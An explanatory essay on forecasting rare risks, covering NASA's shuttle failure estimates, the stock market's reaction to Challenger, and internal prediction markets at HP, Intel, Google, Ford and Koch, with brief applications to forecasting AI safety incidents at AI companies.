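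The retrospective model benefits from hindsight. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, excluded what NASA had learned from the two accidents and found that a detailed analysis just before Challenger would still have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about five times too low.

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and 25 flights are too few to show whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 was closer to the true risk. At 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 22% chance of losing at least one shuttle by then. At 1 in 10, it had a 27% chance of losing no more than one.

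One early analysis put the odds of failure at 1 in 35, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite later work by the analyst Stan Kaplan showing that the near-misses before Challenger could have been used to estimate a much higher risk than NASA's. John Shannon, who managed the programme in its last years, was therefore too generous when he said there had been "no way to know at the time".

### The stock market on the day of the accident

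People outside NASA were trading shares in its contractors all along. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, studied the shares of the four main contractors on the day of the Challenger accident. The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. By 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, because there were so many sell orders.

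| Contractor | Role in the shuttle | Share of sales from NASA | Fall in the first hour | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Solid-fuel boosters | 18.2% | 6.0% when trading resumed | 11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | 8.5% at its lowest | 3.3% |
| Rockwell | Orbiter and main engines | 11.9% | 6.1% at its lowest | 2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | 5.1% at its lowest | 2.1% |

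The Rogers Commission did not blame the booster seals until June, but Thiokol's shareholders had lost about $200 million on the first day. Maloney and Mulherin roughly estimated that the disaster eventually cost the company close to that amount in settlements, forgone profits on repair work and a lost contract.

Thiokol also depended on NASA more than the others, so its shares should have fallen furthest even if traders had no idea of the cause. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this explains a fall of about 4.5%. A 2016 post on the blog Information Transfer Economics objects that one shock hitting all four companies could have produced the same prices by chance, so there is no evidence that the market identified the cause within minutes. The early prices partly support this objection. In the first hour the other three fell about as far as Thiokol, and the only difference was that Thiokol's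 trading was halted. A common shock explains the closing prices less well, because by then Thiokol had fallen by more than six times its usual daily variation and the others by less than twice theirs. Still, this was only one accident, and a random guess among the four companies would have been right a quarter of the time.

Maloney and Mulherin also did not find the insiders who might have moved the price. They found no record of insider sales that day, although engineers and junior managers did not have to report their trades. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol between the explosion and the halt avoided only about $114,000 in losses. Buying shares in the other three companies as they fell and selling at the close would have earned 0.5%, less than the Dow Jones index gained that day. Traders could have guessed that the boosters were the most likely part to fail without knowing about the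 seals, and Ullian's count suggests that this would have been a reasonable guess.

Thiokol's share price was slightly up on the morning of the launch, although its engineers had recommended a postponement because cold weather might stiffen the seals. Maloney and Mulherin also found no unusual trading or bets against the company around earlier launches. Shares were a poor way to bet on this risk. An engineer who thought the launch had a 10% chance of disaster, and correctly foresaw that a disaster would cut the share price by 12%, could have expected to gain 1.2% by betting against Thiokol, but the price typically moved by 1.9% a day. At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected gain would have been 0.12%.

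### Odds that nobody could bet against

A contract on the shuttle itself would have been far more attractive. If management had had to sell contracts at its official odds, $1 would have bought a payout of $100,000 if the shuttle was lost. An engineer who put the risk at 1 in 100 would have expected to collect $1,000. Management would soon have had to raise the price, and it would have learned how many engineers disagreed. There are good reasons not to open such a market, the first being that some of the customers could cause the accident. But with no one betting against them, managers could repeat the official figure without penalty as long as the shuttle came back safely. Even if the true risk were 1 in 100, a manager who said 1 in 100,000 would have an even chance of getting through 69 flights before a loss contradicted the figure.

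Jones writes that the shuttle's existence was often under threat, and that NASA inflated its launch rate and savings to win support. An honest failure estimate of 1 in 100 would have immediately undermined that case in Congress. Companies that judge the risks of their own products have a similar conflict of interest, including Anthropic when it publishes risk judgments about its AI models.

Scoring the managers' forecasts might not have helped much, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 100 and a manager reports 1 in 100,000. If NASA had paid 100 tokens minus 100 times the Brier score, the false report would have lowered the manager's average payment by 0.01 tokens per flight. The logarithmic score, on the same scale, would have lowered it by 5.9 tokens, because its penalty is severe when something a person called almost impossible happens. For rare disasters, the Brier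 score gives people very little reason to distinguish a small risk from a negligible one.

The managers may not have understated the risk deliberately. Feynman allowed that they might have sincerely believed their figure, although he also suggested that they wanted to secure funds. He later proposed that senior officials preferred not to hear about problems, but admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that managers had followed the rules. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, the shuttles had come back, and NASA gradually came to treat the erosion as normal. If she is right, fear of losing funds explains less of the error. Having someone to bet against the managers would have been useful in either case, since a bookmaker who sincerely believes the wrong odds still loses money and has to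 ask why.

The counterparty would also have had to be willing to bet openly. Robert Lund, a Thiokol manager, dropped his opposition to the launch after a more senior Thiokol executive told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering one. Thiokol reassigned Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch, after he testified to the commission. Engineers who expected such treatment might not have placed a bet under their own names. Career incentives cause the same problem in companies' internal markets.

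### One accountable number

The best argument for appointing an odds-setter is that outsiders can demand the reasoning and check it. The Air Force could trace NASA's booster figure to an arbitrary assumption, and Feynman could compare the figure of 1 in 100,000 with the flight record. From a market price of 1 in 50, NASA would have learned that it should worry, but not about what. A risk model breaks the total risk into parts that engineers can fix. In the early 1990s, for example, a study of the shuttle's heat shield found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the accident risk from tiles, so inspectors knew where to look first. An agency can also commit itself to a limit on risk, as NASA has since done by setting maximum tolerable levels of risk to crews. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes these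 levels as guidance on "how safe is safe enough".

An audit only helps if someone acts on it, and NASA quoted 1 in 100,000 despite the Air Force's objections. An average risk per flight also leaves out what is unusual about a particular launch. Challenger launched at 29°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Even if managers had used an honest estimate of 1 in 100, they would not have known from it how much worse the odds were that morning.

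After the accident, NASA redesigned the boosters and created a safety office that reported directly to its administrator. The commission also asked for an outside audit of the agency's risk assessment. The National Research Council spent 14 months on it and argued that safety staff should assess risks and programme managers should decide what to do about them. It also urged NASA to rely more on numbers. Many people at NASA resisted because full analyses were expensive and the statistics seemed too subjective. But an independent study for the Galileo launch put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 78, and a fuller study in 1995 put it between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. NASA's own estimates settled at roughly 1 in 100.

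A more honest estimate of the failure odds did not prevent the loss of Columbia. Insulating foam broke off the external tank during launch and punctured the wing. Paté-Cornell and Dillon had pointed out two years earlier that debris from the tank's insulation was hitting the heat shield, and that separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. The board that investigated Columbia concluded that the post-Challenger reforms had failed, partly because the safety staff still depended for funding on the programmes they checked.

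In 2004 NASA gave its safety organisation formal technical authority in decisions about risk. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, credits this change with giving dissenters a better route of appeal and safety staff more senior technical jobs. The report is the safety organisation's account of itself, but both changes made it easier for someone inside NASA to say that the official risk estimate was too low.

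## Hewlett-Packard and Intel: small groups betting on sales

Companies want accurate sales forecasts because a bad one leaves them with unsold stock or unfilled orders. But they often use the official forecast to set quotas and bonuses, so a salesperson who expects a good quarter may prefer to hide it. From 1996, economists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tested whether small groups of employees, first at Hewlett-Packard (HP) and later at Intel, would produce better forecasts by betting.

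### Hewlett-Packard's lunchtime exchange

In *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Chen and Plott (2002) describe twelve forecasts they ran at HP between October 1996 and May 1999. One was of the staff's profit-sharing bonus. The other eleven were of monthly sales of eight products, mostly three months ahead because HP had little use for shorter-range forecasts.

For each forecast, the economists divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and opened a market for each range. A contract paid $1 if the result fell in its range and nothing otherwise. They chose this design over a simpler single contract that paid in proportion to sales because laboratory markets in such contracts had sometimes failed to combine what the traders knew.

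Typically 20 to 30 people from HP's marketing and finance departments signed up, and between 7 and 26 traded. Chen and Plott added about five staff from HP's research laboratories who knew little or nothing about the products, so that the others would have someone to trade with. HP was reluctant to let employees lose their own money, so each participant received some contracts and a small amount of cash. In some rounds the contracts covered only every other range, which gave participants a reason to trade. The markets ran for a week on an order book. They were open only from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. and from 4:30 p.m. to 8 a.m., because managers didn't want trading to distract people from work. Participants traded under ID numbers and could follow what each number did, although Chen and Plott assumed that colleagues would talk.

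To get a forecast, Chen and Plott averaged the prices in the last half of the trades and rescaled them to add up to $1. They then treated every figure within a range as equally likely and calculated expected sales. The prices needed rescaling because they added up to more than $1 in all twelve cases. In theory, a trader could have profited by selling one contract on every range, but this took several trades while prices were moving. This difficulty doesn't explain why the total was never below $1.

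HP had official forecasts for eight of the twelve events, and the market's forecast was closer to the result in six of them.

| Product and month of trading | Active participants | Error of official forecast | Error of market forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, November 1996 | 26 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| B, January 1997 | 20 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| C, May 1997 | 21 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| D, May 1997 | 21 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
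| B, May 1997 | 21 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| C, June 1997 | 24 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| D, June 1997 | 24 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| E, June 1997 | 24 | 28.3% | 24.9% |
| Average | | 22.0% | 19.8% |

Chen and Plott call this a considerable improvement, which seems too strong. The average error fell by about two percentage points, and half of the gain came from Product A. A forecast with no real advantage would win at least six of eight comparisons about one time in seven. Their significance test gave p-values of 0.07 to 0.08 when they ignored the highest range of sales, and 0.02 to 0.03 when they included it. The eight comparisons came from only four separate months, so they are not independent.

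The comparison could also understate the market's value. Participants could not see the official forecast until trading closed, but anecdotal evidence suggests that HP staff used the market's activity more than once when preparing that forecast.

The market did better at showing which way the official forecast was wrong. In all eight cases, traders put more than half the probability on the side of the forecast where sales ended up. For Product A, they put an 86.5% chance on sales falling below the official figure of 249, and sales came to 220. For Product B in January 1997, they put only 53.8% on the correct side, though sales fell 37% short of the official figure. Chen and Plott had warned that a market will produce no information if its participants have none.

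The last three forecasts can't be compared with official ones, but they give reason for caution about small groups. The errors were 49% and 53% for the two forecasts with 12 active participants each, and 10% for the one with 7. The products sold only 10 to 30 units in the month, so their sales may just have been hard to forecast.

### Correcting for caution and shared information

When seven people trade eight contracts, a buyer will often find no seller. Chen, Fine and Huberman of HP therefore developed a two-stage method for small groups, described in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (2001). Participants first traded in a market, mainly so that the researchers could measure each person's attitude to risk. They then reported their own probabilities, and a formula adjusted the reports for risk attitude and combined them.

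Risk attitude matters because a cautious person spreads bets more evenly than their beliefs justify. Suppose someone believes a product has an 80% chance of meeting its target, but hedges and reports 65%. An organiser who knows how cautious this person is can recover the 80% by raising both 65% and 35% to the power of 2.24 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For a person who likes risk, the exponent is below 1.

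The formula then multiplies everyone's adjusted probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. This calculation is correct if all outcomes were equally likely initially and each person has independent evidence. In the laboratory, where the experimenters knew the true probabilities, the method did much better than both the market and the best individual participant.

However, colleagues' evidence usually overlaps. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2002) changed the method to remove the effect of information that everyone already has. The journal version, *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Information-Aggregation Mechanisms*, appeared in 2004.

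The engineers from the first section show why the correction matters. Suppose that all three know that such security incidents happen 5% of the time. Two have nothing to add and report 5%, while the third has seen a flaw and reports 30%. The uncorrected formula multiplies the three reports as if each were new evidence, and gives 0.1%. The corrected version counts the shared 5% once. It converts each report to odds, divides by the shared odds to find what that person adds, and multiplies the shared odds by the results:

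(1/19) × 1 × 1 × 8.14 = 0.43, or 30%

It is difficult to find out what information everyone shares. Chen and colleagues used a coordination game, in which participants earn money by matching one another's reports. Private evidence doesn't help them guess what others will report, so they do best to report what they think is common knowledge. But participants can match on any number they all expect the others to choose. In a company, this could easily be a figure that a manager has announced, even if nobody believes it.

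The method would still work fairly well there. Colleagues who repeat the manager's 5% in both stages don't affect the combined estimate, so they no longer dilute the engineer's 30%. But if she fears for her career and says 17.5%, the result is 17.5%. The correction also leaves the pool open to manipulation. If one of her two colleagues reports 0.1% to get the model released, the combined estimate drops from 30% to 0.8%.

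Later researchers have looked for simpler corrections. In *pivoting*, which the economists Asa Palley and Jack Soll introduced in 2019, each person gives an estimate and a guess at the others' average estimate. If the average estimate is higher than the average guess, some people probably have private evidence for a higher number, so the organiser raises the average estimate, in the basic form by the difference between the two averages. If three people report 5%, 5% and 30%, and each guesses that the others will say 5%, the estimate rises from 13.3% to 21.7%. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a stronger correction.

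Betting pools need a similar correction. In *Pari-mutuel information aggregation mechanisms with public knowledge*, Bullen and McKenzie gave laboratory participants both private and public information and found that the public information limited how well the odds reflected everything the group knew.

HP later began selling internal markets. In April 2008 The New York Times listed it among the suppliers and reported that dozens of large companies were testing such markets.

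### Intel's tickets on sales ranges

Intel had a similar problem with its sales forecasts. Jay Hopman of Intel wrote in 2007 that information from customers was often biased by the time it had passed up through the sales teams, according to the abstract reproduced in Midas Oracle's blog post *INTEL BUSINESS CASE*. The post warns that Hopman called Intel's tool a prediction market although it worked differently.

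The tool was a modified betting pool, which Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017) describe in *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*. The organiser divides the possible sales figures into ranges and gives each participant a budget of play money. Participants use it to buy tickets on the ranges they think likely, and can see how many tickets have been bought on each range. Ticket prices rise over time. As in any betting pool, each range's share of the tickets is its implied probability. Once the company knows its actual sales, it splits a cash prize among the holders of tickets on the correct range.

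Suppose ten people buy 200 tickets between them and the prize is $500.

| Sales (thousand units) | Tickets | Implied probability | Payment per ticket if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90 | 10 | 5% | $50.00 |
| 90–100 | 30 | 15% | $16.67 |
| 100–110 | 80 | 40% | $6.25 |
| 110–120 | 60 | 30% | $8.33 |
| 120–130 | 20 | 10% | $25.00 |

The expected sales are 107,500 units. Anyone who agrees with these probabilities expects $2.50 from a ticket on any range. A salesperson who knows that a large customer is about to place an order might give the top range a 20% chance. A ticket on that range is worth $5 to her, so she buys more of them, which raises its implied probability.

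A pool suits a small group because a person can always buy a ticket, whereas on HP's exchange a buyer had to find a colleague willing to sell. The probabilities also add up to 100% automatically. The main disadvantage is that people gain by betting late, as insiders do at racecourses. Intel's rising ticket price discourages this.

Plott and three colleagues had tested that remedy on Caltech undergraduates in *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Axelrod, Kulick et al., 2007). Each betting round lasted two minutes, during which the ticket price rose steadily from 90 to 210 units of play money. There were six equally likely outcomes, and each student privately received three clues, each with a one-in-three chance of being correct. A student relying on those clues alone would have picked the right outcome about 38% of the time. The outcome with the most tickets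 was correct in 91 of 132 rounds, or 69%.

In some cases the students then bet again with the same clues and a new prize, after seeing the first round's odds but not its outcome. Together, the rising price and the repeated round removed the favourite-longshot bias. Axelrod and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from people betting while the odds are still changing, not from a human tendency to overrate small chances. This is encouraging for forecasting rare events, although an outcome with a one-in-six chance is not very rare. Roust and Plott, in *The Design and Testing of Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, developed another two-stage pool to discourage misleading early bets.

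Intel's pool did well, but not dramatically better than the company's usual forecasts. The working paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), reports that at short horizons the pool was more accurate than the official forecast 59% of the time. It would take about 120 independent comparisons to distinguish that rate from a coin toss, and comparisons within a quarter aren't independent, because sales of different products tend to rise and fall together. The rate also doesn't measure how much smaller the errors were. The published version says that the pool's forecasts often beat the internal forecast and were especially accurate at short horizons and for products that Intel sold directly, where its staff were closest to the customers.

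### What sales could not test

Sales are easy to bet on because the finance department reports an undisputed figure every month or quarter, so participants soon learn whether they were right. Chen and Plott note that markets predict better as traders gain experience with them and with each other. At a company that asked about serious AI incidents, participants might need years to get comparable practice.

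The trials also posed little risk to people's careers. HP employees traded under ID numbers, could not lose their own money, and were only forecasting sales. At worst, a pessimistic trader implied that a product would sell badly, whereas an engineer who bets that a security incident will happen implies that colleagues have missed something dangerous.

The participants also had little reason to manipulate the forecasts, because HP still used its official figures to set quotas and pay. If a company based quotas on the market instead, a sales manager who expected an extra $2,000 in bonuses from a lower quota would willingly lose $50 pushing the price down. Sales markets, including one that Ford ran later, are therefore better evidence that insiders have useful information than that they would reveal it when they have a reason to hide it.

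Neither company asked anyone about a danger, and both designs would need changes before they could be used for that. HP's calculation treated extreme results only roughly. Chen and Plott tried both ignoring the top range of sales and placing all of its probability at the bottom of that range. The choice usually made little difference, but for Product E, including the top range cut the error from 25% to 17%. For a question about how much damage an accident might cause, the top range could contain most of the expected harm.

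An Intel-style pool has trouble with very small probabilities. With 200 tickets and a $500 prize, the only ticket on an otherwise empty range would win the whole prize if the result fell there. Buying that ticket makes sense only if the range has more than a 0.5% chance, so the smallest nonzero probability the pool can show is 0.5%. Such a pool could have distinguished the shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 from the managers' 1 in 100,000. To distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, it would need tens of thousands of tickets, and participants who could tell the difference.

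## Google, Ford and Koch Industries: what internal exchanges got right and wrong

The trials at HP and Intel were small, and economists designed them. Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries set up their own, mostly larger exchanges, on subjects from project deadlines to the price of spandex in China. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) analysed the trading records of all three in a draft of *Corporate Prediction Markets*. The journal version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), anonymises Koch as "Firm X".

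### How the three exchanges worked

Bo Cowgill, then a Google employee, and several colleagues opened Google's exchange in April 2005 as a side project. Any employee could trade. The main questions were about the company's quarterly goals, such as whether a product would launch on time or how many users Gmail would have. Each question had two to five possible answers, and each answer had a contract that paid one unit of play money if the answer proved correct. Google showed the prices on its internal home page.

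About a third of the questions were for fun, such as how good the next Star Wars film would be. In an earlier paper on Google alone, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that trading on the fun questions rose and fell with trading on the serious ones, so the fun questions probably did not draw people away from them.

Each quarter Google gave every trader the same amount of play money, then converted their final holdings into raffle tickets for $10,000 of prizes, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. The raffle gave traders no reason to gamble, because each extra unit of play money added the same amount to their chance of a prize. A prize for only the top few traders would have encouraged long shots (see the first section).

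Google used an order book without an automated market maker, but one employee wrote a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades. When the prices of all the answers to a question added up to more than 1, the robot often sold every answer. Prices at HP had added up to more than $1 in every market, but at Google the median time for such an excess to disappear was about two minutes.

Ford and Koch used software from Inkling Markets that ran Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Ford limited trading to staff with expertise in marketing, engineering or vehicle design. To forecast weekly sales, it used a single contract per vehicle model that paid in proportion to that week's sales, a design HP's economists had avoided. It also opened markets on whether possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group at a given price.

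At Koch, a senior manager in strategic planning invited 58 employees to trade, and 57 did. They bet on economic statistics, commodity prices and politics. The manager also hoped the exchange would teach colleagues to think in probabilities, because they tended to say something either would or would not happen. Koch paid no prizes but publicised its most successful traders.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
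|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Mechanism | Order book | Automated market maker | Automated market maker |
| Reward | Raffle for $10,000 a quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift cards | Publicity for the best traders |

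Koch's traders made only about nine trades per question, so an order book might often have shown no current price.

### Against the companies' own forecasters

An expert at Ford forecast each model's weekly sales 11 days before the week began. Ford kept these forecasts secret from nearly all the traders, so most traders could not copy them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the expert's forecasts for six models over 13 weeks with the market's forecasts from immediately before the expert issued each one.

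Google and Koch had no official forecasts for most of their questions, but experts had helped set up the questions. At Google, the Gmail product manager might divide the possible number of new users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. If the manager's judgment was perfect and traders had nothing to add, each range would trade at about 20%. Koch also asked whether a figure would be above or below a threshold that an expert had chosen to give even odds. For these comparisons, Cowgill and Zitzewitz used prices from the first 24 hours of trading to limit how much traders could benefit from later news.

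| Market | Compared with | Observations | Market's mean squared error as a share of the expert's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | Official forecaster | 78 | 74% | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for products | Expert's ranges | 257 | 73% | 0.00004 |
| Koch, economic figures | Expert's ranges | 1,330 | 92% | 0.002 |
| Koch, economic figures | Expert's threshold | 748 | 91% | 0.002 |

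The markets did better in all four comparisons. At Ford, their mean squared error was about 25% lower. Squaring exaggerates differences, so the typical error was about 14% smaller.

The Ford p-value of 0.104 means that if the market and the expert were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. It does not mean that the market had a 90% chance of being better, because that also depends on how likely this seemed beforehand. The market may still have been better even though the p-value missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the gap had stayed the same, about two more months of forecasts would have brought the p-value below 0.05.

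A small p-value can also accompany a small improvement. Koch's p-values are far smaller than Ford's because Koch had many more forecasts, but its markets reduced the squared error by less than a tenth. The test treats observations as independent, which overstates the evidence, because a bad week for car sales affects all six Ford models and the 257 observations at Google come from only 52 questions.

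The comparison with Ford's expert is the most informative because Ford planned its production around the expert's forecasts. Setting ranges for a Google market was a minor task, and the people who did it may not have tried as hard. Ford's expert still knew something that the traders did not. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz used both forecasts to predict sales, the best combination gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, so Ford would have done best to use both. At Google and Koch, the experts' ranges added nothing useful to the market prices.

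The published introduction, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), gives the same 25% and 0.104 for Ford. A Sex, Drugs and Economics blog post on the paper, *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015), raises the problem of survivorship, since markets that perform badly are less likely to last long enough to be studied. The researchers also had ties to the companies. Cowgill worked at Google until 2009 and later received funding, and Zitzewitz had been a visiting scientist there. The forecasters Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland argue in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) that academic work generally overstates the benefits of such markets. Google and Ford had both closed theirs by 2015.

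### Optimism about the company's own projects

A market can beat an expert and still make predictable mistakes. In a 2005 post on Google's blog, quoted in IFTF's *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well*, Cowgill described how the company checked whether its market prices were calibrated. Cowgill and Zitzewitz later sorted trades into 20 price bands and found that both Google's and Koch's markets were roughly calibrated.

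Google's traders were too optimistic about Google. On questions with two answers, the answer that was better for the company traded at an average of 46% but came true in only about 20% of those trades. The gap was probably not just bad luck, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

Most of the optimism concerned deadlines. Traders overpriced on-time completion of projects by about 24 percentage points. They showed no clear optimism about the quality of Google's products or demand for them, and were slightly pessimistic about external news. Employees had the most control over deadlines and the most to gain from looking as if they would meet them, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz considered whether some were manipulating prices by betting on their own projects to impress management.

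Other evidence suggests that much of the optimism was sincere. When Google's shares rose by 2%, roughly a typical daily move, the prices of good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 points relative to an average day, and the effect soon disappeared. Someone trying to impress a manager has no obvious reason to try harder when the share price rises. Recently hired employees were also more optimistic. Most had come straight from university and may not have realised that Google's official targets were goals rather than forecasts. Google advised its teams to set targets they would meet only 65% of the time.

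Google's traders also underpriced unlikely answers, the reverse of the favourite-longshot bias at racecourses. The researchers' fitted line implies that a contract trading at 5% in a question with five answers would pay out about 8% of the time. If an AI company's staff traded the same way, their prices would understate small risks. The calibration results also grouped all prices under 5% together, so they cannot show whether employees could tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

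Ford's market on car features was much less accurate. Features that divided employees traded at middling prices, but apparently none of them reached the required level of interest in the focus groups. Ford's automated market maker opened every feature at 50%, so a few cautious trades could have left the price too close to that figure. This doesn't seem to fully explain the error, because the pattern was the same after 100 trades. Traders seem to have treated a split among colleagues as an even chance of success, when it was a sign that customers would not be keen.

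Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 abstract reports an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, but the published abstract reports one only at Google. This may be because betting on good news at Ford always meant buying a contract, so optimism there would look the same in the data as a preference for buying over selling.

Ford still used its market to make decisions. *Ford Taps Cloud-Based Prediction Market* (Needle, 2011) reports that the company dropped the in-car vacuum and a Ford-branded bike carrier after weak trading. If traders tended to overprice features, a low price for a feature was fairly good evidence that customers would not want it, although nobody knows how the two products would have sold. *Experience from hosting a corporate prediction market* (2013), Ford's own account, reports that the correlation between the market's predictions and actual results was strong in some cases and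 weak in others.

After about two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that feature contracts paid out according to their final market price instead of the focus group's verdict. Economists call this a beauty contest, because each trader tries to guess what the others will think. Any price can then be self-fulfilling if everyone expects it. Using this rule for a question about catastrophic risk would leave nothing to correct the price, though AI companies might be tempted to do it because the question could take many years to resolve. The official failure odds that NASA's managers repeated between accidents had the same problem.

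Koch's traders showed almost no bias from the start. They were experienced, but their questions were also easier in one respect, because they were forecasting events they could neither influence nor take credit for. For some questions, such as the future price of oil, they could also look up prices on public futures exchanges. Koch's results are good evidence that a small group can produce calibrated prices, but weak evidence that the same group would do so about its own work.

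### How the optimism faded

Google's traders became less optimistic over the two and a half years of data. Assuming a steady rate of change, Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that traders initially overpriced the best outcomes by about 21 points and that this bias had essentially disappeared by the end.

In the theory from the first section, good forecasters gradually win money from bad ones and so gain influence over the price. At Google this could happen only within a quarter, because everyone started each quarter with the same amount of play money. The market instead improved through changes in who traded and how. Only 36% of one quarter's traders came back in the next, and those who had done well were more likely to return. Traders with good past results bet against optimistic prices and went on to earn more.

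Experience alone seems to have mattered less. People who had traded more were better at avoiding overpriced favourites, but in the 2013 analysis they were no less optimistic than others with similar past success. A company can't assume that frequent trading will make its staff less optimistic. It also needs some staff who are better judges than the rest, and enough questions to identify them.

Optimism also varied over the life of a market, from negligible in the first few trades on each contract to about 16 points between the hundredth and two-hundredth. Only 46 of the 157 markets in this analysis had that many trades, so the pattern may reflect which subjects were popular. Still, heavy trading at Google did not guarantee that prices were free of optimism.

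Google could also quickly tell its better traders from its worse ones, because it asked 25 to 30 questions a quarter and traders learned the answers within three months. A company that asked only a few questions a year about AI incidents would need much longer to do this.

### Insiders betting on their own projects

Cowgill and Zitzewitz used Google's records of project assignments, and a survey in which employees named their friends, to identify trades by people working on the project a market was about and by those people's friends. These insiders made about 10% of trades. They leaned towards optimistic outcomes and did not systematically make or lose money.

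The optimism of Google's insiders is surprising, since people on a project ought to know more than others about whether it is late. On a racecourse, stable staff who knew that a horse was unfit would bet against it. Google's insiders may have believed too strongly in their teams, or they may have cared more about how a project looked than about earning a raffle ticket. The data can't separate these explanations, and the evidence of optimism is statistically clear only for friends of project members. The estimate for project members themselves is similar in size but too imprecise to rule out chance, though they were clearly more likely to buy contracts than to sell them.

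Other well-placed employees did better. Cowgill and Zitzewitz expected long-serving software engineers at headquarters to be the best connected, and reported that they were less optimistic and more profitable than other traders. The profits are clearest for engineers in general, whose returns averaged about nine points higher per contract when they traded with non-engineers. Longer service was associated with less optimism but had no measurable effect on profits. The 2008 paper had found that programmers leaned optimistic, so these results are less certain than those about prices.

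GE found a similar pattern in a 2006 market on new product ideas for one of its energy businesses. The winning idea received $50,000 of research funding. *Examining Trader Behavior in Idea Markets* (Spears, LaComb and colleagues, 2009) found that people who had submitted ideas tended to buy large amounts of them at above-average prices. GE's contracts paid out according to the market's own closing prices, so traders could profit from backing a bad idea.

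Suppose an AI company asks the team that built a model's safeguards whether anyone will get around them within 90 days. The team knows the safeguards best, but a breach would count as its own failure, much as a missed deadline would for a Google project team. If only team members trade, nobody will correct their optimism. At Google, about 90% of trades came from people outside the project and its circle of friends, and some of them understood the subject well enough to bet the other way.

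The company should therefore still let the team trade, but also invite people who understand the system and have no stake in its reputation, such as engineers on other products. The company's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, might also qualify, although its members look good when they find one and could lean the other way. Recording each trader's relationship to the project, as Google could, would show whether the safeguards team and the red team were trading at very different prices. Knowing that they disagreed would be more useful than knowing the average of their views.

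This remedy depends on having enough informed outsiders. Google had 1,465 traders, but when only three people understand a question, as in the first section's example, there may be no outsider who knows enough to bet confidently against the insiders.

### Colleagues who sit together trade alike

Even a large group of traders may contain fewer independent opinions than it seems. The 2008 paper used the locations of Google employees' desks to test whether people who sat near each other made similar bets. If a colleague ten feet away already held a contract, a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to be on the buying side. People on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities. Working relationships had a smaller effect than sitting nearby, and friendships had little effect.

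Traders at Google made bets similar to those of people they were sitting near or had sat near three months earlier, but not to those of people they would sit near three months later. Cowgill and colleagues could make this comparison because Google's US employees moved offices about once every 90 days. The pattern suggests that neighbours were influencing one another, rather than that Google had simply seated similar people together.

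An organiser should therefore not treat forecasts from a safety team that shares a room as independent. Extremizing their average would make the company more confident merely because its staff had talked to one another. Sitting together might matter less for questions central to people's work, since employees would also discuss those in meetings.

### An executive responds to the price

For six quarters in a row, Google set a goal of hiring a senior executive to run an important new project, and failed each time. Traders on its internal exchange had rated the chances of success very low. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive acknowledged that employees had seen the failure coming and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then investigated, changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and made the hire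 that quarter.

The joke suggests that employees were willing to contradict management's stated goal, at least on a subject like this and as part of a crowd. But after six failures, management would have known without a market that hiring was going badly. The public price may have mattered more because it made the problem embarrassing. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which goals got a market, to test whether markets improved projects' results, but Google had too few goals for the experiment to detect an effect of any plausible size.

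Management can also make a forecast wrong by responding to the price. Suppose the engineer from the first section buys contracts until the market puts the chance of a security incident at 30%, and the company then finds and fixes the flaw. No incident happens, so she loses her 30.5 tokens and the market appears to have exaggerated the risk. If this happens often, the people who give the most useful warnings may have the worst records. A company could reduce the problem by running a market on whether a review will find a serious flaw within 90 days, so that the engineer wins her bet if the company investigates and finds the flaw.

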